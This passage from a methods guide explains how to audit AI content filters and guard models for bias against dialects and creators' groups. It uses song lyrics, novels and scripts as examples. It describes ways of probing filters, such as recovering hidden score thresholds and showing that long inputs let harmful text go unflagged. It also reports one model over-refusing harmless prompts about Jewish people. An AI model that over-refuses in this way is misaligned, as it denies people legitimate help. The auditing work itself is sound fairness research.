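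To measure the first kind of frequency, the auditor counts trigger words (words that raise the filter's score) and divides by the length of the text. A 500-word lyric with six trigger words has a trigger rate of 12 per 1,000 words. A list of swear words is the easiest starting point. Barman, Awekar and Kothari (2019), in *Decoding the Style and Bias of Song Lyrics*, compiled one from online sources, applied it to about half a million songs and released it with their code. Such lists miss unusual spellings. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found that most of the profanity in the chat messages it examined from the online gaming platform used altered spellings, abbreviations or substitutes. Lyrics can have the same problem when a transcriber replaces letters with asterisks, so the auditor should convert known variants before counting and check a sample by hand.

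A swear-word list won't contain everything a particular filter reacts to. To find the rest, the auditor can remove one word at a time from sample passages and record how far the score falls. This list will probably include identity words such as "gay" and dialect words such as "finna" (about to). The auditor needs to count these separately from the swear words, because adjusting for them would remove the bias the audit is meant to detect.

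For the second kind of frequency, the auditor looks up how often each word occurs per million words in a large collection of general English, takes the base-10 logarithm, and averages over the text. A word that occurs 1,000 times per million scores 3. Word counts cannot detect unusual grammar. Every word in "he be working" is common, but the construction is rare in standard written English. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word of a text, reflects both rare words and unusual grammar. The auditor should calculate it with a model unrelated to the filter.

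Few companies publish their filters' training data, but public collections give some idea of what is rare in it. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched for African American English in 12 collections used to train language models. It made up an estimated 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in all but one collection, which was limited to educational pages. Even these figures may be too high, because native speakers who checked a sample from one collection found features of African American English in fewer than half of the texts that the researchers' classifier had identified. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

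Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters for choosing training documents. Thirteen gave lower average scores to web pages in African American English than to pages in the English associated with white Americans, so they were more likely to discard the African American English pages. The researchers did not match the pages on content, so profanity could explain some of the difference. In a second test, 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of spoken African American English than tweets or hip hop lyrics. Rarity is a poor explanation, because such transcripts are scarce online. The slang and swearing in tweets and lyrics are a more likely explanation.

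### Other differences between works

Several other features can affect both a filter's decisions and the comparison between groups.

| Feature | How to measure it | How it can distort a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words | A long text has more chances to trigger a flag, but one swear word counts for less in an averaged score |
| Repetition | Share of lines that repeat an earlier line | A chorus multiplies the trigger words in it |
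| Violence and sexual themes | Ratings by people who do not know the filter's decision | Many policies restrict them, and they often occur alongside swearing |
| Era | Year of release or publication | Swearing and slang change over time |
| Genre | Catalogue tags, checked by hand | Genres differ in themes, wording and reputation |

Barman and colleagues calculate repetition as (1 − number of distinct lines ÷ total number of lines) × 100. A song with 40 lines, of which 24 are distinct, scores 40. Each repeat of a chorus line that contains one swear word adds one to the trigger count. Comparing the trigger rate for the full lyric with the rate for its distinct lines shows how much repetition contributes.

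An auditor should also draw equal numbers of songs from each group in each year, because the frequency of swearing in songs changes over time. In the same study, swear words were almost ten times as frequent in recent chart songs as in those of the 1980s. Until about 1995, chart songs contained fewer swear words than other songs.

Length matters most for very short texts. In *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, Jiang and Vosoughi (2020) found that many of the tweets Perspective API scored highest were short and contained a single curse word. "Oh shit! Is that a spider web?" scored 0.91, while a tweet calling immigrants "invaders" scored 0.47. Scores also differed by the user's apparent race and age, which they attribute largely to profanity serving as a proxy for both. They based this on reading the highest-scoring tweets and did not test how much of the difference remained among tweets with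 equal amounts of profanity.

### Confounders and mediators

A confounder differs between the groups and affects flagging, but is not part of the group difference under study. A mediator is a feature through which group association affects flagging. These are the main causal paths when the auditor groups songs by their creators:

```
Creator's group → dialect words → flag
Creator's group → genre → swearing, violence, sexual themes → flag
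Creator's group → artist's name shown to the filter → flag
Creator's group ← auditor's choice of songs → release year → wording → flag
```

The first three paths carry the effect of the creator's group to the filter's decision. The fourth exists only because the auditor chose newer songs from one group than from the other, so release year is a confounder. Balancing release years across the groups removes this path without removing anything the audit should measure.

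*Regression adjustment for causal inference* (Ho, 2025), a guide for medical researchers, recommends adjusting for confounders but generally not for mediators or colliders. A collider is a feature that two other features both affect, and chart success could be one. Suppose record companies promote group B's songs whatever their lyrics, but promote group A's only if they are explicit. Group A's hits will then be more explicit than group B's, even if the two groups write equally explicit songs overall, so restricting an audit to hits would create a difference between the groups. Ho also advises choosing controls from causal assumptions rather than from statistical patterns in the data, since a confounder and a mediator can have identical correlations with the outcome.

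Health researchers face a similar problem with race and socioeconomic position. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* explains that the racial difference remaining after adjustment for socioeconomic position estimates the whole effect of race if socioeconomic position is a confounder, but only the part that does not pass through socioeconomic position if it is a mediator. The calculation is the same in both cases, so researchers must rely on causal assumptions to choose between these interpretations.

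Whether a feature is a confounder or a mediator can depend on how the auditor defines the groups. Genre is mostly a mediator when the groups are Black and white songwriters, because a songwriter's background influences what kind of music they make. If the groups are songs about gay couples and songs about straight couples, genre is closer to a confounder, so it makes sense to compare country songs with other country songs. If the groups are two language varieties, dialect words are part of the difference between the groups, and adjusting for them would leave little to study.

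Adjusting for the wrong feature can also defeat the purpose of a disparate-impact audit. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) quote the legal scholar Ian Ayres's argument about *Griggs*, the Duke Power case. Adjusting for whether applicants had a high-school diploma would probably have shrunk the gap between the company's Black and white applicants. But the diploma requirement was the practice being challenged, so the adjustment would have hidden the disparity the workers were complaining about. Adjusting for swear words has the same effect if the complaint is that a filter penalises swearing its policy allows.

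### Two disparities, for different readers

An audit can estimate two disparities. The total disparity is the difference in how often the filter flags each group's works, after adjusting for confounders such as release year. It includes differences that arise because the groups' works differ in dialect, genre and swearing. The disparity at equal policy-relevant content is the difference in flag rates between the two groups' works when those works are alike in the respects the filter's policy covers.

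Writers, librarians and any developer choosing a filter for training data need the total disparity because it shows whose work the filter removes. The engineers who maintain the filter also need the second disparity. If it is large, the filter treats similar works differently, and the engineers have an error to fix. If it is close to zero while the total disparity is large, the dispute is about the policy.

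Filters define policy-relevant content differently. Chance and Chang note that Llama Guard 3's hate category covers content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. A slur used affectionately within a group should not meet that definition. ShieldGemma's policy names racial slurs, so the same use arguably violates it. The Roblox study counts profanity itself as a policy violation, a rule that would not suit a chatbot that helps adults write novels.

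Guard models also disagree in practice. When Stranisci and colleagues compared three of them, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.60), but Llama Guard agreed much less with either (0.34 and 0.30). Llama Guard's categories emphasize privacy and intellectual property, while politically sensitive topics were among the categories Qwen3Guard reported most often. An auditor testing all three should choose each model's controls separately, based on its written policy, before seeing the results.

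### Splitting a gap into two parts

A small invented example shows how much of a gap a difference in swearing can explain.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of songs with profanity | 60% | 20% |
| Flag rate for songs with profanity | 50% | 40% |
| Flag rate for songs without profanity | 5% | 4% |
| Flag rate for all songs | 32.0% | 11.2% |

The gap is 20.8 percentage points. Some of it exists because group A has more songs with profanity, and some because the filter flags group A's songs more often within each category. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate the two parts, which Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) set out in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*. The composition part multiplies the difference in each category's share by the average of the two groups' flag rates. The treatment part multiplies the difference in flag rates by the average of the two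 groups' shares:

Composition: (60% − 20%) × 45% + (40% − 80%) × 4.5% = 18.0 − 1.8 = 16.2 points

Treatment: (50% − 40%) × 40% + (5% − 4%) × 60% = 4.0 + 0.6 = 4.6 points

About three quarters of the gap therefore comes from composition. The split changes if the auditor uses one group as the standard instead of averaging. If the filter treated group A's songs as it treats group B's, group A's overall flag rate would fall from 32.0% to 25.6%, so treatment would account for 6.4 points of the gap and composition for 14.4. If the filter instead treated group B's songs as it treats group A's, group B's rate would rise from 11.2% to 14.0%, so treatment would account for 2.8 points and composition for 18.0. Songwriters in group A would probably care most about the 6.4 points, because that is how much their flag rate would fall under equal treatment. An auditor should choose the main split in advance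 and report all three.

The method needs only shares and flag rates, so anyone can repeat it from a published table without access to the copyrighted lyrics. But because it is arithmetic, it cannot identify a cause. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* includes this caution about its own use of the method.

Broad categories can make equal treatment look unequal, as wide bins can in matching. Suppose the filter flags 20% of songs with a few swear words and 60% of songs with many, whichever group they come from. If three quarters of group A's songs with profanity contain many swear words and half of group B's do, the filter will flag 50% of group A's songs with profanity and 40% of group B's. Those are the rates in the table, even though the filter treats songs with similar amounts of profanity identically. With three categories instead of two,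 the treatment part falls from 4.6 points to 0.6.

The composition part can also be unfair. In this example, the filter is about ten times as likely to flag a song with profanity as a song without it. If the policy forbids profanity, the 16.2 points follow from the rule. If the policy allows it, they come from errors that fall mostly on group A, and subtracting them would repeat the mistake in the diploma example.

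### Regression adjustment

With several features to consider at once, the number of categories quickly becomes too large and the auditor needs a regression. The usual choice for a yes-or-no decision is logistic regression:

log-odds of a flag = a + b × group + c × violence + d × sexual content + ...

Here b measures how the odds of a flag differ between groups when the other features are equal. Most readers will find percentages easier to understand, so the auditor can use the fitted model to predict each work's chance of a flag twice, once as if it came from group A and once as if from group B, and report the average difference. If no song in group B is as violent as group A's most violent songs, the model is extrapolating at that end of the scale, and the auditor should say so.

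*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) tested six scoring methods on YouTube comments, tweets and two sets of interviews, controlling for word categories, grammar and meaning (measured with embeddings). Most of the methods still showed bias related to expressions from African American English. Controls this broad can also remove part of the dialect's own effect, so the total disparity could be larger than the bias that remained.

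Jung and colleagues propose a way to control for many features without hiding part of the disparity. They studied 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011, and used all the available information, including race, to estimate each person's probability of carrying a weapon. Among people with the same estimated probability, police searched Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians. This disparity was substantially larger than in an ordinary regression that controlled for all the other information. They also calculated how strong an unmeasured difference would have to be to change the result.

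An auditor of songs could ask trained reviewers to apply the filter's written policy to a sample of lyrics, then use all the measured features to predict the probability that a reviewer would find a violation. The final comparison would control only for this probability, so swearing would matter only as far as it makes a violation more likely. However, a policy violation is a matter of a reviewer's judgement, unlike possession of a weapon, which a search can establish. If the reviewers are harsher on African American English, as the annotators in Sap and colleagues' study were, the predicted probabilities will contain the same bias and the adjustment will hide it.

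### Grouping by keyword and masking words

A simpler control is to compare only texts that contain the same keyword, as Davidson and colleagues did with tweets. If a filter classifies two such texts differently, the difference must come from something else in them. In Chance and Chang's test on slurs, the rest of the text made little difference to Llama Guard 3, which assigned nearly all the posts it flagged to its hate category, whether the slur was used in a reclaimed or hostile way.

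Keyword groups work less well for books, because most long novels for adults contain at least one swear word. The auditor can instead group novels by trigger rate, or divide them into passages and compare those that contain the word. If the gap between groups disappears within every keyword group, vocabulary accounts for it, but the total disparity is unchanged.

Masking tests the effect of the words more directly. The auditor replaces each trigger word, runs the text through the filter again and compares the results. Suppose masking the profanity in the earlier example lowers group A's flag rate from 32.0% to 20.0% and group B's from 11.2% to 8.0%. The gap falls from 20.8 points to 12.0, so the profanity itself accounts for 8.8 points. This is well below the 16.2 points that the decomposition assigned to composition, probably because songs with profanity also tend to be more violent. The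 decomposition counted the effect of the violence as part of the effect of profanity, while masking left the violence in place.

Replacing a word with an ordinary word of the same grammatical type is usually better than masking it with asterisks or deleting it. Asterisks may raise the score if the filter's training data contained many censored insults, and deletion may leave a broken sentence. A placebo copy, with the same number of randomly chosen harmless words replaced, shows how much of the change in score comes from the disruption of replacing words.

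Masking can also test dialect spellings. Replacing "goin" with "going" throughout a lyric doesn't change its meaning, so a large drop in the score would show that the filter penalises the spelling. Masking words that carry meaning is harder to interpret, because a threat without its central verb may no longer be a threat, and a lower score would then be correct.

### Using typos to test for unfamiliar spelling

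A filter may give dialect texts higher scores simply because their spellings were rare in its training data. If so, any unusual spelling should have a similar effect. Kim, Choi and Kim tested this in *Not Safe for All* (August 2026), a study of the safety systems around image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each of 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful image requests from standard American English into five other varieties of English.

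The researchers also made a control for each rewritten request by adding random typos to the standard version. A program swapped, deleted and replaced letters until the typo version was about as far from the standard version as the dialect version was, measured by embedding distance. They repeated this with five sets of random typos. The difference between the dialect's effect and the typos' effect estimates how much the filter reacts to the dialect beyond general unfamiliarity.

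The table shows the percentage-point change in the false positive rate on harmless requests. For standard English, the rate was 15.6% for NSFW-T, an open-source classifier, and 3.8% for LatentGuard, which compares requests with a set of harmful concepts.

| Variety | NSFW-T: dialect | NSFW-T: typos | LatentGuard: dialect | LatentGuard: typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | +16.8 | 0.0 | +4.3 | +3.1 |
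| Chicano English | +28.2 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +3.5 |
| Singapore English | +5.7 | +0.4 | +4.8 | +3.4 |
| Indian English | +0.1 | +0.1 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Jamaican English | −7.5 | −0.1 | +2.7 | +5.2 |

Unfamiliar spelling cannot explain NSFW-T's results, because typos left its false positive rate almost unchanged while Chicano English (a variety influenced by Spanish) nearly tripled it. Kim and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the filters in general, but their figures for LatentGuard's false positives suggest otherwise. Typos account for about 70% of the increase for African American English and Singapore English, and they raised the rate more than Jamaican English did.

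The OpenAI Moderation API flagged almost no harmless requests in any variety of English, but it missed most harmful ones. It caught 30.0% of harmful requests in standard English and 3.1 percentage points fewer in African American English. Typos alone lowered the rate by 1.2 points.

The typo control does not separate the effect of dialect from that of casual tone. Many of the standard requests were lists of keywords, such as "urban skatepark, dynamic jump trick", and the rewriting often made them chatty as well as changing the dialect. In one example, the boy on the skateboard was "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. A casual rewrite in standard English might also have raised the score, but the study did not include one. Native speakers did not check the dialect versions. The researchers had another model translate them back into standard English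 and found that the meaning was preserved, but this check could miss added slang because the second translation could remove it.

In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues trained their own classifier only on standard English. Its false positive rates for the five varieties differed from its rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 points. When just 1% of the training requests were in the other varieties, the average difference fell to 0.1 points. The training and test requests came from the same machine rewriting, so real dialect would probably be harder to learn. But if developers can remove most of the difference by adding dialect examples, rarity in the training data is one of the reasons a filter burdens a group. An auditor who adjusted for how common each text's words are would therefore remove part of the total disparity.

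### Adjusting refusals for toxicity

Comparisons of chatbot refusals have a similar composition problem. If a test contains more hateful prompts about one group than about another, a model may refuse more prompts about the first group while treating both alike. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) adjusted for this in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, a May 2026 audit of 21 language models with downloadable weights. They calculated how often each model would have refused prompts about a group if the group had the same mix of toxic and harmless prompts as the whole test:

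adjusted refusal rate = refusal rate on the group's toxic prompts × toxic share of the whole test + refusal rate on its harmless prompts × harmless share of the whole test

They then subtracted the adjusted rate from the observed one and called the result the toxicity-adjusted refusal gap. Suppose half of all prompts in a test are toxic, but the share is 55% for prompts about group A and 45% for those about group B. A model refuses 30% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. Its observed refusal rates are 21% for group A and 19% for group B, and both adjusted rates are 20%. The model treats the groups identically, but the gap is +1 point for A and −1 point for B because it measures the effect of each group's mix of toxic and harmless prompts.

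Al Hasan and Biswas explain the gap this way when they define it, but the caption of their results table wrongly describes positive values as over-protection and negative values as under-protection. In their results, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, so it was plainly overcautious about this group. Yet its gap for Jewish people was −0.53 points, which would count as under-protection under the caption's description.

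The gaps for individual groups were also small, at most 1.2 points in either direction, because the test has nearly equal numbers of toxic and harmless prompts. The adjustment would matter more for novels or songs if one group's works contained much more violence. An auditor who uses it should compare the adjusted refusal rates between groups. Two categories may also be too few. A chatbot could reasonably quote a bar fight but refuse to quote a graphic torture scene, and a reference label of "violent" would cover both.

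## Running long works through a filter and recording its decisions

Most filters can take a song lyric whole, but the auditor usually has to split a novel or film into passages, or submit a summary or other substitute. This choice, the wording of the prompt and the rule for counting a flag can each change the measured gap between groups, even if the filter stays the same.

### What to submit

| Submitted | What the audit tests | Main problem |
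|---|---|---|
| Full text | Decisions about the work itself | Many filters cannot take a whole novel at once |
| Excerpt | Decisions about one scene | The choice of scene can decide the result |
| Synopsis | Decisions about a summary | More violence per sentence than the film, and no dialogue |
| Subtitles | Decisions about what characters say | A silent murder disappears, though subtitles for deaf viewers may add "gunshot" |
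| Film frames | An image filter | The script plays no part |
| Title only | What a language model already associates with the title | Nobody can check the answer against a passage |

Mahomed and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write television scripts from 3,309 synopses. They then ran OpenAI's moderation endpoint, the filter behind ChatGPT, over the synopses, the generated scripts and 81 real scripts. The endpoint flagged real scripts far more often than generated ones, but the difference could come from length as well as content, because the real scripts averaged 11,728 words and the generated ones averaged 576 in a pilot test.

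Checking film frames requires an image filter, which has its own biases. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three image classifiers over photographs that were all safe for work. All three wrongly flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men, in one case by 17.9 percentage points. An audit of frames could therefore find a gap between films about women and films about men that is unrelated to their stories.

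### Splitting a work into passages

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard model with downloadable weights, reports that most guard models read at most 1,024 or 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The larger limit is roughly 1,500 words. If the software drops the rest without warning, an auditor who submits a novel has tested only its first few pages. An auditor can check for this by adding a sentence that the filter reliably flags to the end of a long harmless text. If the filter passes the combined text but flags it when the sentence comes first, it may not have read the end.

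HaloGuard avoids this by sliding a window along the text and flagging the whole input if any window is unsafe. With windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048, a 10,000-token text needs about four. A 100,000-word novel, at perhaps 130,000 tokens, would need more than sixty, and a false positive in any one of them would flag the whole novel.

Suppose the filter flags each passage independently with probability p. A single passage escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n passages escape with probability (1 − p)^n, so

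P(at least one flag) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Flag rate per passage | 10 passages | 100 passages | 1,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |

In the first two rows, the filter flags one group's passages twice as often as the other's. The difference is only a tenth of a percentage point per passage, but it grows to about 9 points between works of 100 passages. The rate per passage also doubles in the last two rows, but there the second group's works are only 1.4 times as likely to be flagged at 100 passages, and the gap disappears at 1,000.

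A difference in length alone can also produce a gap. If the filter flags 0.1% of each group's passages, but one group's novels average 150 passages and the other's 75, it will flag about 14% of the first group's novels and 7% of the second's. This gap counts towards the total disparity, although the filter flags both groups' passages at the same rate.

Passages from the same work are not independent, because they share an author, characters and a plot. A violent scene may run across several passages, and a filter that reacts to a character's name may do so every time the name appears. Overlapping windows also contain some of the same sentences.

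Suppose a filter flags 1% of passages overall, but only in war novels, which make up half of the corpus. The rate within war novels is then 2%. If each book has 100 passages and flags are independent within a book, the filter flags about 87% of the war novels and none of the others, or about 43% of all books. If the 1% rate applied to every book, the share would be 63%. Two groups can therefore have the same passage rate and very different shares of flagged books. The auditor should count flagged works directly and report the passage rate beside that count.

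The size of the passages also affects what a filter flags. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested three small open language models on sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments, first one at a time and then in numbered lists of up to 6,000 tokens. Llama 3 flagged 37% of the Wikipedia comments when it judged them one at a time, though human raters had labelled only 11% toxic. It caught nearly all the toxic comments but wrongly flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. In the long lists, the share of sentences it flagged was closer to the true share, but it missed more of the harmful ones, especially when harmless sentences greatly outnumbered them. It also found harmful sentences more reliably near the beginning of a list.

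The lists were random sentences with no story, and the models are now old, so the figures will not apply to novels, and the direction of the effect may not either. In a regression by Proebsting and colleagues, longer texts were more likely to be wrongly flagged, or to receive higher scores, on every service except Llama Guard. An auditor should therefore try at least two passage lengths.

A filter may miss harmful content in a long passage because the harmful words make up too small a share of the text, or because the filter becomes unreliable on any long text. *LongGuard* (2026) separates these causes with a control that repeats an unsafe passage until it fills the full length. If a filter catches the repeated passage but misses a single copy surrounded by neutral text, the first cause is more likely.

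A cut can also separate a line from the context that changes its meaning, as when one passage ends with "I'll kill you" and the next begins with "she said, laughing". Cutting at scene or chapter breaks avoids most of these splits, but the passages then vary in length. If the passages have a fixed length, the auditor can run each book again with every cut shifted by half a passage. A flag that appears under only one set of cuts probably depends on missing context.

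### The surrounding prompt

Small changes to a language model's instructions can change its response. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab (2023) asked five models to justify removing Toni Morrison's *The Bluest Eye* from a library's shelves as unsuitable for children. Deleting the word "shelves" consistently triggered the safety features of Google's PaLM 2. Changing "children" to "minors" made one of Meta's Llama 2 models refuse much more often.

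Yu and colleagues asked six models 17 questions about each of their 400 books. Depending on the question, the share of answers with warning language ranged from 19 percentage points higher for challenged books to 1.5 points lower. The gap was largest for the question about why the book had been challenged or restricted. Its premise is false for books with no recorded challenge, so the wording probably created some of the gap. The gap was smallest for the question about each book's most controversial or explicit scenes, which invited warnings about every book.

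The auditor should settle on a few neutral prompt wordings before the main run and report the results for each. The auditor should also start a new conversation for each work, so that one novel cannot affect the verdict on the next. Any uploaded files should have plain codes for names, because a filename containing the title would spoil a text-only test. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tests whether a filename alone can change a language model's assessment of a document.

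The record should also state whether the audit used the chatbot's web interface or its developer interface (API). Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) found that web interfaces consistently applied more restrictive moderation than APIs, so an audit run through an API may understate the restrictions ordinary users encounter.

### Which outcome to record

When Mahomed and colleagues tried ChatGPT in late 2023, each prompt or answer appeared normally, appeared in orange with a warning, or disappeared behind a red notice. The API returned only flags and scores, so they could not tell from their large-scale audit whether a screenwriter would have seen a warning or lost the text.

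Chatbots now often respond to sensitive books with cautious language. Yu and colleagues counted only 30 refusals in 40,800 answers, but answers about challenged books contained warnings more often than answers about other books. An audit that recorded only refusals would have found almost no difference between the two groups.

Warnings are harder to count than refusals. Yu and colleagues used a program that searched for phrases such as "mature content" and "explicit", and its labels matched human checks 94% of the time. But a keyword search can count "there is nothing explicit in this book" as a warning. Such errors will distort the comparison if they are more common for one group's books, so the auditor should check a sample from each group by hand. Some answers fit no obvious category. When Education Week (2023) asked ChatGPT about the books removed in Mason City, ChatGPT sometimes advised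 reading reviews or consulting educators.

If a filter returns categories, the auditor should save all of them and decide which count as violations. Google's service, for instance, scores text for health, politics, and religion and belief, none of which is objectionable in itself. Proebsting and colleagues used each text's highest category score as its overall score. Under that rule, an inoffensive film about a rabbi could score highly because the service correctly identified its subject. The overall score would then be a misleading measure of wrongful suppression, but the separate category scores would show why it was high.

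### Repeated runs

Some filters return different results when run repeatedly on the same text. Mahomed and colleagues ran one generated script, based on the first episode of *Game of Thrones*, through the moderation endpoint 100 times. The running averages and variances of its scores began to settle after about 20 runs. They therefore ran every generated script 20 times, which gave most episodes 40 to 60 runs across their different synopses, and each real script 60 times. However, they based the choice of 20 runs on a single script, and other scripts may need a different number.

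More recent filters can be steadier. *BELLS-O* (2026) ran most of its content filters five times and found that the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.0074. Overall accuracy can hide changes in individual decisions, though, because a text that gains a flag can cancel out one that loses it. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial filter in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian) and found that its decision changed at least once over three identical runs in 74 of 2,332 cases (3.2%). In English, five of the filter's six detectors had the same false positive rate every time, while the share of harmful cases caught varied for all six. Repeating runs may therefore matter less for harmless texts, but a violent novel probably scores closer to the filter's threshold than SITO's harmless messages.

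If a single flag on any run is enough to count a script as flagged, adding runs makes that result more likely. A script with a 5% chance of a flag on each run, independently of the others, has a 64% chance of being flagged over 20 runs and a 95% chance over 60. The formula is the same as the one for passages, with runs in place of passages. Recording the share of runs with a flag avoids this problem, because more runs make that share more precise without pushing it up.

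Proebsting and colleagues ran each text only once because their dataset was large and some services were expensive. A reasonable compromise is to run a sample several times first, then rerun the whole corpus only if many decisions change between runs. Both works in a pair should get the same number of runs.

### Recovering a hidden threshold

A company may publish a filter's scores without saying where the threshold lies. Mahomed and colleagues recovered the thresholds of OpenAI's endpoint from 269,578 outputs. For each category, the threshold had to lie between the highest score that was not flagged and the lowest score that was.

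| Category | Highest score without a flag | Lowest score with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.619996 | 0.620002 |
| Sexual content | 0.529 | 0.531 |
| Harassment | 0.4194 | 0.4201 |
| Hate | 0.338 | 0.566 |

A score of 0.5 was therefore a violation for harassment but not for violence. To compare categories, the researchers divided each score by the first number in its row, so that any result above 1 counted as a flag. A violence score of 0.31 became 0.5, half the level needed for a flag. This adjustment is less reliable for hate because the interval is wide. If the real threshold was close to 0.566, the adjusted hate scores were about two thirds too high.

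The method assumes the filter compares the score it returns with a fixed threshold. If any unflagged text scores higher than a flagged one in the same category, that assumption is wrong, perhaps because the company changed the threshold partway through. Each threshold also applies to only one version of a filter, and Proebsting and colleagues had to work the thresholds out again for their later audit.

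### Logging versions and dates

Mahomed and colleagues tested version 006 of OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Within weeks OpenAI had moved to version 007, which behaved quite differently in preliminary tests, and 006 no longer seemed to be available. Newer audits have the same problem. xAI withdrew Grok 4.1 Fast from its API before the BELLS-O study's repeated runs.

Each row of the log should contain the work, passage and run number, the exact prompt, the settings, the version the service reports, the time and the complete response. The log should also include failed calls, because long texts may time out more often. If one group's novels are longer, dropping the failures would remove more of that group's work.

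If an auditor runs all of group A's books on Monday and all of group B's on Thursday, and the filter is updated on Wednesday, the auditor cannot distinguish the effect of the update from a difference between the groups. Submitting the two works in each pair one after the other, in random order, makes it likely that the same version of the filter processes both. Rerunning a small fixed set of texts every day helps to show when the filter has changed.

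### When the model knows the book

A model that recognises a famous book may judge it by its reputation. Yu and colleagues gave the models only titles and authors, so every difference they measured came from the question or from what the models had already learned, for instance from news reports of book challenges.

They argue that models exaggerate the link between challenged books and sex, but the models mentioned sex too often for both sets of books, and the excess was larger for the unchallenged ones. By their estimate, about 65% of the challenged books and 5% of the others contain sexual content, while the models' answers mentioned it 87.5% and 44.5% of the time. The gap in mentions was therefore 43 points, smaller than the estimated 60-point gap in content. A mention could also be a statement that a book has no sexual content. These results are weak evidence that a reputation for controversy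 caused the excess.

Answers based only on a title can also be wrong or hard to judge. According to EPIC's *AI Harm Report*, ChatGPT invented an author for one existing book and answered that *To Kill a Mockingbird* did not include a sex act. EPIC treated the second answer as a mistake because the novel centres on a sexual assault case. But readers learn of the alleged assault through courtroom testimony, so it is arguable whether the novel describes a sex act. If the question were about a specific passage, reviewers who disagreed could at least refer to the same text.

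Supplying the text does not guarantee that the model will rely on it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites research by Sun and others in which language models used as judges attended more to a text's authorship label than to its content. A model could likewise attend more to a famous title than to the text itself.

The auditor can test whether the model recognises a book by asking it, in a separate conversation, to name the source of a passage. *OWL* (2025) does this with passages from world literature, in versions with names intact, masked and absent. A correct answer shows that the model recognises the book, but a wrong answer does not rule out vaguer familiarity.

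Models' familiarity varies widely between books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how much of each book 14 models had memorised. For Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, the figure ranged from 0.59% to 5.46%. For Junot Díaz's *Drown*, it was zero in ten of the models and never above 0.37%. These figures measure only one kind of familiarity, because a model can describe a book's reputation without being able to reproduce its text. If one group's books are better known than the other's, auditors may mistake the effect of fame for an effect of group association. They can reduce this risk by also matching works on fame, perhaps by number of reader reviews.

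### Reducing recognition

Removing names is the easiest way to make a work harder to recognise. Mahomed and colleagues replaced the characters' names in their synopses with "Character A", "Character B" and so on, but missed some nicknames and misspelt names. Invented names read more naturally. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) gave characters consistent new names while preserving their ranks and relationships, then tested five models on 508 questions about 170 scenes. Four of the models lost between 3.5 and 9.7 percentage points of accuracy on average, so the original names had been helping them. But renaming leaves the dialogue and plot unchanged, so a model that knows *Beloved* well could probably still identify it. Replacement names should also suggest the same group as the originals, because changing "Yusuf" to "Character A" may remove what the audit is testing.

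Obscure works, and works published after the model's training data ended, are harder for the model to recognise. But using only these works restricts the corpus. Obscure books differ in content from popular ones, and there may be too few recent books to form good pairs. The auditor must also turn off web search so that the model can't look the book up.

Another option is to commission new passages in a known author's style. *What is Good?* (2026) did this to study how a language model scores literary quality, comparing passages by Morrison and four other authors with imitations on different subjects. The study acknowledges that the imitations were also worse, so their lower scores did not prove that the originals had scored higher because the model recognized them. For a filter, quality matters less than matching the violence and sexual content of the original, which would be difficult.

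The most informative approach is to run each work three ways: title only, full text without the title, and both together. Suppose a guard model flags 30% of group A's novels and 10% of group B's by title, but 12% and 10% by text. Reputation is then a likely source of the title-only gap. If adding the titles to the texts raises group A's rate from 12% to 22% and leaves group B's at 10%, the titles are affecting decisions even when the model also receives the full text. If adding them changes nothing, the result is ambiguous, because the titles may have no influence alongside the text, or the model may already have identified the novels from the text alone.

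## Measuring the gap between groups

Suppose an auditor runs a filter over 500 novels from group A and 500 from group B, all acceptable under the reference label. The filter flags 90 of group A's novels (18%) and 60 of group B's (12%). These counts can look like a serious disparity or almost none, depending on the measure.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | a − b | 6 percentage points |
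| Ratio of flag rates | a ÷ b | 1.50 |
| Odds ratio | [a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ [b ÷ (1 − b)] | 1.61 |
| Ratio of pass rates | (1 − a) ÷ (1 − b) | 0.93 |
| Group A's rate over the rate for all works | a ÷ overall rate | 1.20 |

Here a and b are the two groups' false positive rates.

### Differences, ratios and odds ratios

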